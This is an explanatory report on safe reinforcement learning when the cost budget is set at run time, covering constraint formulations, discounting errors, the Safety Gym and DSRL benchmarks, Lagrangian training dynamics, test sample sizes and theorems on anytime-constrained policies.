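# Safe reinforcement learning when the safety budget is set at run time: what carries over from benchmarks to deployment

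## Costs, budgets and what it means to keep within one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which represents something unwanted, such as damage, risk or money spent. The system must earn its reward while keeping the cost within a budget. Researchers usually set that budget before training and do not change it.

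In commercial use, the budget is not always known before training. On the Chinese online platform Meituan, for example, advertisers state at the start of each day what return they want on their advertising money and the most they will pay, and software then bids for advertising slots on those terms. The software learned to bid from a month of recorded auctions, before the day's target was set, and retraining it for each of the platform's tens of thousands of advertisers is impractical. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, call this the real-time budget constraint problem. A real-time budget becomes known only when the trained system is in use, and it may differ between runs or change during one.

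### The standard model

Training produces a *policy*, a rule that takes in the current situation (the *state*) and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. One run of the policy from start to finish is an *episode*: a day's bidding, a car journey, 1,000 steps of a simulated robot. At each step $t$ the policy picks an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t \ge 0$, and a new state follows with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Add a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, a maximum length $H$ and a budget $b$, and the result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which papers in the field mostly cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book:

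$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, c, \rho, H, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of possible states and actions. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Write $\tau$ for the record of one episode, $R(\tau) = \sum_t r_t$ for its total reward and $C(\tau) = \sum_t c_t$ for its total cost. The standard problem, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, set it out, is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

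$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)] \le b.$$

The constraint on the right is more contentious than the objective on the left, because it limits only the average cost over many episodes, and a user who sets a budget may well have meant something stricter.

### Four forms of constraint

Let $C_k$ be the total cost up to and including step $k$. The table lists four requirements from least to most strict and applies each to an example from Tetteh and Fleming, in which the budget is 25, 90 of 100 episodes cost nothing, and the other ten cost 100 each.

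| Constraint | In symbols | The example policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le b$ | Meets it: the mean is 10 |
| Probabilistic | $\mathbb{P}(C > b) \le \delta$ | Meets it only if $\delta$ is at least 0.1 |
| Per-episode | $\mathbb{P}(C \le b) = 1$ | Breaks it |
| Anytime | $\mathbb{P}(C_k \le b \text{ for every } k) = 1$ | Breaks it |

(The order of the first two rows is loose, for reasons that come up below.)

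Most algorithms use the expected-cost form, largely because it is convenient. Expected cost adds up over steps in the same way as expected reward, and so, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out, an algorithm can fold the two into one quantity. The usual method puts a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - b),$$

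raising $\lambda$ while the mean cost is over budget and lowering it when the mean is under. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the rest. But the price reacts only to the mean, so two policies with the same mean cost produce the same adjustment even if one of them spreads the cost evenly and the other piles it into a few disastrous episodes. There is a second limitation, which matters more for real-time budgets: the price that training settles on suits one value of $b$. Give the finished policy a smaller budget and nothing in it responds.

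The probabilistic form caps the chance of going over budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative limits with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A driver might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flat battery, but would find little comfort in knowing that average consumption is below capacity. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected and probabilistic forms for robots that must avoid collisions, and states that the two are not equivalent. The example policy in the table has an acceptable mean cost but goes over budget one time in ten. Conversely, a policy with a cost of 20 in 95 out of 100 episodes and 1,000 in the other five goes over budget only 5% of the time, yet its mean cost is 69.

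A tight enough limit on the mean cost does limit the probability of exceeding the budget. Because cost is non-negative, Markov's inequality gives $\mathbb{P}(C > b) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/b$, so a designer who wants at most a 5% chance of exceeding 25 could require a mean of at most 1.25. Wachi and colleagues call this kind of substitution a conservative approximation, meaning that every policy that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies the original, but some good policies that satisfy the original are ruled out. The resulting policy is usually more cautious than the original constraint requires.

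The last two forms must hold with certainty. Lin and colleagues adopt the per-episode constraint because a single violation could be catastrophic in some fields. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) introduces the anytime constraint, which applies at every moment of an episode, including the end.

When costs cannot be negative, these two requirements are the same. The running total never falls, so if the final total is within the budget, every earlier total was too. The reverse is immediate, since the end of the episode is one of the moments that the anytime constraint covers. Wachi and colleagues turn this into something a controller can use. Define the remaining budget by $z_0 = b$ and $z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$. Then the episode's total stays within $b$ exactly when

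$$c_t \le z_t \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

A limit on an episode's total cost can be checked at each step if the system tracks $z_t$. A fixed cap on each step's cost, such as a speed limit, is a different requirement because it involves no running total. Passing the check at one step does not guarantee that the next step can pass it. For example, a car may take a low-cost road into a valley where every road out would exceed its remaining budget.

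The equivalence fails if a step can lower the total. In McMahan and Zhu's example, the budget is the capacity of a car's fuel tank, the cost of each road is the fuel the car burns on it, and a filling station counts as a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres, the route burns 60 before the first station, and the driver plans to take on 40 there. The total at the end would be 20, which meets the per-episode constraint, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station. The same difference arises in practice in Meituan's bidding system, which counts revenue as negative cost and so starts each day in breach of a limit that only later sales can satisfy.

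When the budget is zero, a limit on average cost is practically as strict as a limit on every episode, because non-negative costs can average zero only if almost every episode has zero cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this property, which in principle lets an algorithm built for expected cost enforce a hard ban. Most benchmark budgets are above zero, so a policy can meet them on average while exceeding them in individual episodes.

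The strictest form of constraint isn't always the best choice. Wachi and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how much safety the problem needs, because stricter constraints usually mean less reward. Strict constraints can also be hard to compute with. McMahan and Zhu proved that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Testing can't fully verify strict constraints either. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 test episodes for each trained policy, which is reasonable for estimating a mean, but a policy that breaks its budget in 3% of episodes would still get through 100 of them without a violation about one time in twenty. No finite test can confirm that a policy stays within its budget with probability one. That takes a proof, which applies to the real environment only to the extent that its model of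 that environment is accurate.

### Discounted cost and actual cost

Many papers do not add up costs as they stand. They multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and constrain the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t$ instead. The habit comes from the treatment of reward, where discounting keeps an endless sum finite. With a budget it is a trap. Take a policy that costs 0.1 at every step for 1,000 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$:

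$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.99^t \times 0.1 = 0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{1000}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 10.$$

The actual cost is $1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 100$, four times the budget of 25, yet the policy easily passes the discounted test.

Rescaling the budget would not fix this, because the size of the gap depends on when the cost falls. A hundred consecutive steps at a cost of 1 each count for about 63 if they open the episode, and for about 0.4 if they begin at step 500. Training on the discounted sum therefore favours policies that delay costs. Discounting also distorts the remaining budget, which Lin and colleagues' algorithm updates as $z_{t+1} = (z_t - c_t)/\gamma$. This rule is correct for a discounted total, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ an untouched budget grows by about 1% a step and reaches 2.7 times its original size after 100 steps without cost.

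The mismatch is common. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) insist that the budget must be on the same scale as the cost it limits. They observe that many tasks state the budget as an undiscounted sum, although the theory uses discounted costs. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, with 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, the software trained its cost estimates on discounted targets, but the scoring used undiscounted totals. Lin and colleagues discounted at 0.99 for their simulated walking robots, also over 1,000 steps, but did not discount in their shorter tasks.

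*SaFormer* (2023) shows how much this can matter. It compared a new method with several existing ones, counting costs both with and without discounting. The new method was roughly level with its best rivals when costs were discounted, but every rival failed the constraint when they were not. The comparison comes from the method's own developers, so the size of its advantage calls for some caution, but the arithmetic gives reason to expect the other methods to fail. For episodes of limited length, a designer can simply set $\gamma = 1$, which suits costs that are not discounted in practice, such as an advertiser's bill.

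### Online and offline training

In *online* training the system learns by acting in the environment. In *offline* training it learns only from a fixed set of recorded data.

Online training needs no previously recorded data, but a system that is still learning what incurs cost will probably exceed its budget. Safety guarantees during training are rare. Of the online methods that Wachi and colleagues list for the expected-cost constraint, only DOPE guarantees safety both during and after training. A common workaround is to train in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody. *SB-TRPO* assumes training happens this way and addresses only the safety of the finished policy.

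Offline training avoids the problem because the system does not act until training is over, and any costs in the data were incurred when it was collected. But the system cannot try anything during training that is missing from the data, which is awkward when the budget is set later. In some of Lin and colleagues' walking-robot tasks, none of the methods they compared stayed within budgets of 20% or 40% of the largest one, even on average. They suspect that the data contained too few episodes with costs that low.

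### Two senses of "real-time"

In this report, "real-time" means that the budget is set at run time. Engineers also use the term for a deadline on computation, where a controller must return its next action within a set number of milliseconds. A system may face either demand without the other. For example, Meituan's advertisers change their targets only once a day, while a robot with a fixed budget may still have to react almost instantly.

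Some ways of adapting to a new safety budget take time to compute. Lin and colleagues' method, for example, replans as it acts. It generates possible future trajectories by repeatedly refining random noise, as many image generators do, and steers them towards high reward and a cost within the remaining budget. This removes the need for retraining but makes each decision slower, as they acknowledge. On one simulated robot, they tried replanning every four steps instead of every step. At most of the budgets, reward fell slightly, with no significant increase in violations. The time saved might be enough for an auction, but the experiment does not show whether it would be enough for a car.

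### A changed budget and a changed environment

After a policy is trained, the user may change the budget, or the environment may start to behave differently. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes these changes in its notation by leaving the threshold out of the CMDP and specifying a safe reinforcement learning problem as a pair of a CMDP and a threshold.

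If only $b$ changes, then $P$, $r$ and $c$ stay the same. What the system learned about the outcomes and costs of its actions still holds, and it has to choose differently among options it already knows. If $P$ changes, the cost estimates themselves may be wrong, and a policy can track its remaining budget exactly while misjudging how much of it the next action will use. Moving a policy from a simulator to a machine is the standard example. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a humanoid robot and a small drone. The expectations and probabilities in their constraints depend on $P$, so a bound proved for the simulator does not automatically hold on the hardware. They also acknowledge that their implementation did not meet some of their theorems' assumptions. The machines still performed well, but this is experimental evidence about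 those machines rather than a guarantee.

In real situations, the budget and $P$ often change together. Lin and colleagues give driving as an example of a real-time budget, because changing road conditions impose new limits on speed and following distance. Rain lowers the safe speed, but it also lengthens the braking distance, which changes $P$.

Changing only the budget can cause *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a policy meets in use and those in its training data. A much smaller budget may require actions that hardly appear in the data, in states that the recorded system seldom visited, even though the environment itself has not changed.

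## The standard benchmarks: one fixed budget, scored on average cost

Most published results in safe reinforcement learning come from simulators in which neither the budget nor the environment's rules change between training and testing. These simulators are modelled on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. Its developers, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, complained in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers were using different environments and test procedures, so nobody could tell which methods worked best.

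### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Each Safety Gym task puts a simulated robot in a cluttered area. The robot is Point (which slides on a flat plane), Car (two driven wheels) or Doggo (four legs). It must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of goals. Each combination of robot and task has three levels of difficulty. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and exists for debugging. Levels 1 and 2 add things to avoid, such as forbidden patches of floor, fragile vases and moving obstacles called gremlins. There are 27 environments in total, and the 18 at Levels 1 and 2 have costs.

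Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 for every constrained algorithm, so the robot may be unsafe in 2.5% of steps. At the start of each episode, the simulator resets the total cost to zero and shuffles the layout, which stops the robot from memorising a route. Going over budget does not end the episode, so a robot that uses up its budget in the first 200 steps can still earn reward in the remaining 800.

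Ray and colleagues defined the benchmark's costs but left the threshold to the system's designer, so the limit of 25 is not part of the benchmark. Other researchers adopted it because Ray and colleagues had chosen it. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after the software that linked it to its physics engine lost support. They added new robots, speed-limit tasks, camera-only tasks, teams of robots and a library of 16 algorithms, and used a limit of 25 in all their reported results. Tetteh and Fleming were still testing algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks in 2026.

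The robot's observations come from motion sensors, a compass and a simulated lidar, while the simulator reports costs to the training algorithm through a separate channel. This matters for budgets set at run time because, unless a designer adds them, the policy's inputs include neither the budget nor the cost accumulated so far. The policy will behave the same way at a given spot whether it has used none of its budget or 24 units of it.

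### Cost during training

OpenAI's release note, *Safety Gym* (2019), emphasized systems that respect constraints while they are still learning. Ray and colleagues therefore reported mean reward per episode, mean cost per episode, and the *cost rate*, which is the total training cost divided by the number of training steps. If the average training episode stays within budget, the cost rate is at most $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met this standard could still include 250,000 unsafe steps.

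The table gives their results over the 18 constrained environments, relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a cost penalty to PPO and a similar algorithm, TRPO. CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) instead computes the penalty from scratch at each update.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
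| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

At the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's excess cost was about 97% lower than PPO's, but its total cost over the whole of training was still about a quarter of PPO's. (The last column counts all cost, including cost within the budget, so it would not be zero even in a run that never went over.) PPO-Lagrangian also gave up reward to reduce cost. On the Doggo tasks it came close to the budget but earned essentially no reward, which suggests that the robot kept its cost low by making no progress on the task.

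Later work often dropped the training measure. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare algorithms only on the reward and cost of the final policy. Ji and colleagues do the same in their main tables, but they also chart how often costs during training fell in bands from strongly safe to strongly unsafe.

*CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, restores a training measure in a different form. It averages the amount by which cost exceeds the budget during training, then divides that average by the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and a run has a cost of 50 per episode for the first half of training and zero for the second half. Its average cost is 25, so it just passes Ray and colleagues' test. On the *CRAX* measure it scores 0.5, because it exceeded the budget by 100% for half of training.

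Ray and colleagues considered counting only the cost above the budget but decided against it because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. That seems right for wear on a machine, where damage adds up, but wrong where someone cares whether the budget is exceeded. They also conceded that their measure cannot distinguish a steady run from a wildly oscillating one.

### How a Lagrangian method learns

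Lagrangian methods are the ones that use the adjustable price on cost, $\lambda$, from the previous section. After each batch of episodes, with mean cost $\hat{C}$, the basic rule for changing the price is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - b)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the price moves. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a budget of 25, a batch that averages 60 raises the price by 0.35, and a batch that averages 15 lowers it by 0.10. Between price changes, the algorithm improves the policy in the ordinary way, scoring each action by its advantage in reward minus $\lambda$ times its advantage in cost. ("Advantage" means how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual choice in that state.)

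Violations during training follow almost directly from this rule. The penalty weight normally starts near zero, so the policy begins by chasing reward, and the weight rises only when the policy actually exceeds its budget. Ji and colleagues started the weight at 0.001 and updated it using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.035. While the policy stays over budget, Adam raises the weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. At one update per batch of 20,000 environment steps, the weight would need nearly 600 episodes to reach 1, where a unit of cost cancels a unit of reward. Ji and colleagues note that a higher starting weight makes exploration safer but may stop the robot from learning the task. Ray and colleagues describe a more basic limit, which is that a method with no memory of past experience and no model of its environment must keep having accidents to learn about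 them.

The Lagrange multiplier also tends to overshoot. Suppose the mean cost has dropped from 60 to 40 and is still falling. Because the cost is still above the budget of 25, the multiplier keeps rising, and it peaks just as the cost reaches the budget. By then the multiplier is too high, so the cost keeps falling to, say, 10. The multiplier then falls, the policy takes more risks, and the cycle starts again. A policy saved at the end of training can come from any point in this cycle.

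The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this oscillation as a serious weakness of an otherwise simple method. It credits Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) with a remedy borrowed from industrial control, the PID controller, which also responds to the size of the current excess and how quickly the cost is changing. Ji and colleagues found that the PID version spent less of its training in the strongly unsafe band, for similar reward. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation than both earlier versions, though only in simulation.

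Even fully trained policies often exceed the budget. In Ji and colleagues' full results, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost is above the limit of 25 on 15 of the 40 navigation tasks, and reaches 63.9 on one. They found that the speed-limit tasks, which involve less randomness, were much easier. They say that every safe algorithm stayed within the limit on those tasks, but their table shows a few exceptions, including a humanoid trained with TRPO-Lagrangian whose cost was 2.38 times the limit.

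### Why the trained policy fits one budget

Even after perfect training, the multiplier $\lambda$ is right for only one budget. For example, suppose the best reward available at a mean cost of $c$ is $10\sqrt{c}$, so each extra unit of cost adds a little less reward than the one before. Maximising $10\sqrt{c} - \lambda c$ gives $c = 25/\lambda^2$, so the policy's mean cost equals a budget $b$ only when $\lambda = 5/\sqrt{b}$.

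| Budget | Price that fits it | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 | 31.6 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 100 |

A policy trained for a budget of 25 has an average cost of 25 per episode, whatever budget the user sets. It therefore exceeds a budget of 10 by 150%, and with a budget of 100 it gets half the reward it could.

Changing $\lambda$ after training would not help, because $\lambda$ affects the policy only during training. An engineer also could not look up the right $\lambda$ for a new budget and retrain once, because in a real task nobody knows the curve relating the two. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a safety requirement into the right penalty before the algorithm runs, which was one of their reasons for preferring budgets to hand-picked penalties. Each new budget therefore requires a new search for $\lambda$.

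### DSRL: learning from recorded data

The main offline benchmark is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), introduced by Liu, Guo and colleagues in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It contains more than 75,000 episodes across 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym (which has similar tasks but shorter episodes), and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Liu and colleagues recorded the episodes while training several online algorithms with a gradually rising or falling budget, then thinned out near-duplicates. The data cover a wide range of costs by design, but a company's logs may not, since its past operations may have been uniformly cautious or uniformly reckless. DSRL includes filters that imitate such gaps, for example by deleting many of the high-reward episodes that had low costs.

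They score safety by normalised cost, which is the episode cost divided by the budget, and count an average of up to 1 as safe. They test each method at three budgets instead of the usual one, using 20, 40 and 80 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 on the other two suites. For each budget, they run training three times from different random seeds and test each result for 20 episodes.

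Most methods train again for each budget, so this tests whether their algorithms can handle several budgets, but not whether a single trained policy can handle a budget set at run time. Liu and colleagues wrote that only methods based on sequence models could adapt to a new budget without substantial retraining or retuning.

The published score also averages over the three budgets, which can hide a failure at the tightest one. A policy that ignores the budget and always incurs a cost of 16 has normalised costs of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 against budgets of 10, 20 and 40, for an average of 0.93. The table would list it as safe even though it exceeds the smallest budget by 60%. A policy with any constant cost up to about 17 would also be listed as safe.

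Lagrangian methods did badly offline. One of them, BCQ-Lag, averaged 3.29 times the budget on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and reached 18.21 times the budget on one running robot. An online algorithm can use real episodes to check whether its policy exceeds the budget, but an offline one has only its own estimate of the policy's cost. Liu and colleagues explain that if this estimate is too low, the penalty almost vanishes. A much cruder method, which copied only the recorded episodes that had met the budget, was safer. It kept its average cost within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, but earned lower reward.

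*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) returns to one budget per suite and makes it tighter, using 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two suites, half the smallest values from 2023. It keeps the 20 episodes, the three training runs and the use of average cost. Its method uses information about the safety of individual states during training, but the paper claims only average safety under this protocol.

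### What 60 test episodes can show

Three seeds with 20 episodes each make 60 test episodes per budget. Suppose none of them goes over. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of 60 clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. The largest $p$ that still leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

So a test with no violations is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of about one episode in twenty. For an advertising platform with tens of thousands of advertisers, each with one episode a day, that rate would mean over a thousand budget violations a day.

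Even the 4.9% bound is generous, because the 60 episodes come from three separately trained policies and the bound applies to their average violation rate. Someone who deploys one of the three has only 20 episodes of evidence about it, for which the same calculation gives a bound of 13.9%. Showing that a policy's violation rate is below 1% takes 299 episodes without a violation, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Running that many episodes is feasible in a simulator, so the small samples are a convention that researchers could change fairly easily.

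The published tables don't support even the 4.9% figure, because they give the mean cost and not the number of violations. By Markov's inequality, a normalised cost of 0.8 guarantees only that no more than 80% of episodes went over budget. Tetteh and Fleming propose also reporting the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, and calling a policy tail-safe if that average is within budget. This is a much better test, because a tail-safe policy must have gone over budget in fewer than 10% of episodes. If 10% or more had gone over, the average of the worst 10% would be over budget too. With 60 episodes, though, that average is based on only six of them.

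### The case for the standard protocol

Fixed budgets and averages have advantages. An algorithm that may incur more cost can usually earn more reward, so comparing two algorithms on reward makes little sense unless both have the same budget. A mean is also easier to estimate from a few dozen episodes than the frequency of a rare event. A rough ranking at one budget may be enough for someone choosing which of ten algorithms to develop further.

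Violations during training are also easy to defend in simulation, where they harm nobody. Ray and colleagues accepted this, but they measured training cost because they expected developers to start training in the real world, because simulators cannot capture human behaviour well enough. Ji and colleagues repeated that expectation four years later. If a developer trains a policy in simulation and then freezes it, the safety of the final policy matters much more than the cost rate.

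In practice, however, results from different papers are less comparable than they seem. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the same tasks with the same budget of 25. The normalised costs were 1.75, 3.65 and 3.30 on one car task, and 1.10, 1.99 and 2.05 on one Point task. Liu and colleagues likewise blame flawed implementations, including the CPO in Safety Gym, for poor results that other papers then repeated. Because the choice of implementation can double the cost, a modest gap between two algorithms from different papers is weak evidence of a difference between the algorithms themselves.

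Ray and colleagues anticipated something close to a safety budget set at run time. They suggested future work on systems that train under one set of safety requirements and then adapt quickly to another. They proposed studying this by moving a robot from level 1 of a task to level 2. But level 2 has more obstacles, so the move changes the robot's surroundings and not its budget. Changing only the budget would have been simpler, since the benchmark doesn't specify one.

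## A theorem on budgets that must never be exceeded

The standard benchmarks score policies on average cost. McMahan and Zhu proved at the AISTATS conference in 2024 that a policy with an acceptable average can exceed its budget by any amount in a single episode. They also worked out what a policy must record to always stay within its budget, and how hard it is to compute the best such policy.

### The constraint

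The goal is still to maximise expected reward, but the anytime constraint replaces the limit on expected cost. For a budget $b$ and episodes of $H$ steps, it requires

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le b \ \text{ for every } k \le H\Bigr] = 1.$$

The probability covers both chance events in the environment and the policy's random choices, so even a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the budget violates the constraint. The theory allows negative costs, such as refuelling, but every example below uses non-negative costs, so the per-episode constraint would give the same answers.

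### Why the policy must record past cost

Proposition 1 states that a policy that ignores its past costs can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses them. The proof uses a two-step example with a budget of 10. The first step has a cost of 10 or 0, with equal probability, whatever the policy does. At the second step, the policy can accept a job with a cost of 10 and a reward of 100, or decline it.

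A policy that records the first cost accepts the job only when the first step cost nothing, and earns an average reward of 50. A policy that ignores the first cost can never accept the job, because half the time the total cost would reach 20, so it earns nothing. The gap between the two grows without limit as the job's reward increases. The environment's state is the same whether the first step cost 10 or nothing, so a policy can't determine the first cost by observing the state.

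An average-cost limit does not rule out this problem. A policy that accepts the job half the time, at random, has a mean cost of 10 and earns 50, as much as the careful policy. But its total cost is 20 in a quarter of episodes. The same can happen with the benchmark robots, which do not normally observe their cost so far.

### Safe on average, over budget by any amount

By Corollary 1, the best policies for expected-cost and probabilistic constraints can violate an anytime constraint by any amount. For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the policy chooses once between a risky action, with cost $M$ and reward $M$, where $M$ is more than 10, and a safe action, with zero cost and zero reward. The best policy under an expected-cost constraint chooses the risky action with probability $10/M$. Its expected cost is $M \times 10/M = 10$, which meets the budget, but choosing the risky action exceeds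 the budget by $M - 10$.

| $M$ | Chance of taking the risk | Mean cost | Overspend when it does | Chance that 60 test episodes miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 990 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 | 94% |

The larger the overspend, the rarer it is, so the worst policies are the ones that a short test is most likely to pass.

Training with a smaller budget makes overspending less common but doesn't reduce its size. With a training budget of 5, the policy takes the risk with probability $5/M$, half as often as before. It still has some chance of taking the risk unless the training budget is zero.

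A zero budget can be very wasteful, though. Suppose we add a third action with a cost of 10 and a reward of 9. It is the best choice for a user whose cost must never exceed 10. But the risky action gives a reward of 1 per unit of cost and the third action only 0.9, so a policy trained on average cost uses the risky action instead at every positive budget up to 10. At a budget of zero, it can use neither and gets no reward, so no training budget from 0 to 10 produces the policy the user wants.

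A probabilistic constraint doesn't limit the size of an overspend either. With a 5% tolerance, the policy can take the risky action in 5% of episodes, however large $M$ is. In a longer episode, once the total cost is over budget, further cost has no effect on whether the constraint is satisfied.

McMahan and Zhu's own proof is slightly less persuasive than this example. They make the overspend arbitrarily large by using a random cost that the policy cannot affect, so no policy could have kept to the budget in those cases. In this example, a safe action is always available, but the policy that is best on average still takes the risk.

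### A small cut in the budget can cause a large loss

Suppose a policy can do two jobs, each with a cost of 5 and a reward of 1. A budget of 10 covers both, but a budget of 9.99 covers only one, so cutting the budget by 0.1% halves the reward. Proposition 2 states the general result that the best achievable reward under an anytime constraint can jump when the budget or the costs change slightly, although it changes smoothly with the rewards.

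| Budget | Best reward, anytime constraint | Best reward, expected-cost constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 4.99 | 0 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.99 | 1 | 1.998 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |

Under the expected-cost constraint, there is no jump, because a policy with a budget of 9.99 can do the first job every time and the second 99.8% of the time. Standard techniques such as linear programming work because of this smoothness, and McMahan and Zhu point out that these techniques fail on the anytime problem.

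When budgets are set at run time, the jumps mean that two users with almost equal budgets may need quite different behaviour. Extra budget can also make no difference, as when a user raises it from 5 to 9.99. Small errors in measuring cost matter too, because if each job really costs 5.001, a budget of 10 covers only one.

### Why the best policy is hard to compute

The proof of NP-hardness uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Any knapsack problem with $n$ items can be rewritten as an anytime-constrained task with $n$ steps. At step $i$ the policy either packs item $i$, which adds its value to the reward and its weight to the total cost, or leaves it. The budget is the bag's weight limit. A policy stays within budget exactly when its items fit, so a fast method for solving every anytime-constrained task would also solve every knapsack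 problem fast, and nobody has found a method that does.

Under an anytime constraint, a policy gains nothing by choosing actions at random. Every action it might choose must be safe, so always picking the best of those actions is just as safe and earns at least as much.

For example, a policy might have a budget of 10 and a choice of three jobs with costs of 6, 5 and 5 and rewards of 7, 5 and 5. The first job has the highest reward per unit of cost, but accepting it leaves only 4, which is too little for either of the others, so the total reward is 7. The best choice is the other two jobs, which give a total reward of 10. In general, the policy may have to compare whole combinations of jobs, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra job.

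An average-cost limit makes the problem easy because it lets the policy exceed the budget in most episodes. The policy can do the first job every time and one of the others 80% of the time, for a mean cost of exactly 10 and a mean reward of 11, but the cost is then 11 in 80% of episodes.

The task in the proof has one state, two actions and no randomness, so the difficulty comes only from the budget. Expected-cost constraints are also hard if the policy can't make random choices. According to *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024), researchers have known for almost 25 years that the best such policy is NP-hard to compute.

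### Two budgets are harder than one

With a single budget, finding a safe policy is easy, even if the best one is too hard to compute. An algorithm can work backwards from the last step to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. If that policy exceeds the budget, no safe policy exists.

McMahan and Zhu proved that finding any safe policy is NP-hard when there are two or more budgets. Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the policy counts the next number against one of two budgets, each equal to half the sum of the list. For the list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, both budgets are 5. The amounts counted against them must add up to 10 and neither can exceed 5, so any safe policy must split the list into two groups that each sum to 5.

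This also rules out approximating the best reward, because an algorithm that guaranteed a safe policy with even 1% of that reward would still have to find a safe policy.

The proof depends on every action using up some of one budget or the other. If a system can always stop or wait without using either budget, doing so is a safe policy, and this particular obstacle disappears. Bidding software can do this by declining to bid, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

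### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

Giving the policy one more number, the sum of its past costs $\bar{c}$, solves the problem in Proposition 1. McMahan and Zhu proved that the policy doesn't need the full list of past costs, because the sum is enough to determine which future costs would keep the total within the budget.

Their method has three steps:

1. Start with the pair (starting state, 0) and list every pair of state and accumulated cost that the system can reach by actions that cannot immediately break the budget.
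2. In each pair, delete every action with any possible cost that would take the total over $b$.
3. Solve what remains as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no constraint.

Working backwards from the end of the episode, the best value at step $h$ is

$$V_h(s, \bar{c}) = \max_{a \text{ allowed}} \Bigl( r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{h+1}(s', \bar{c} + c)\bigr] \Bigr),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $c$ is the cost of the action. A pair with no allowed actions gets a value of $-\infty$. Any action that might lead there also gets $-\infty$, so the policy avoids it. The backward calculation therefore keeps the car from earlier out of the valley that it can't afford to leave, which a check on the next step alone would not.

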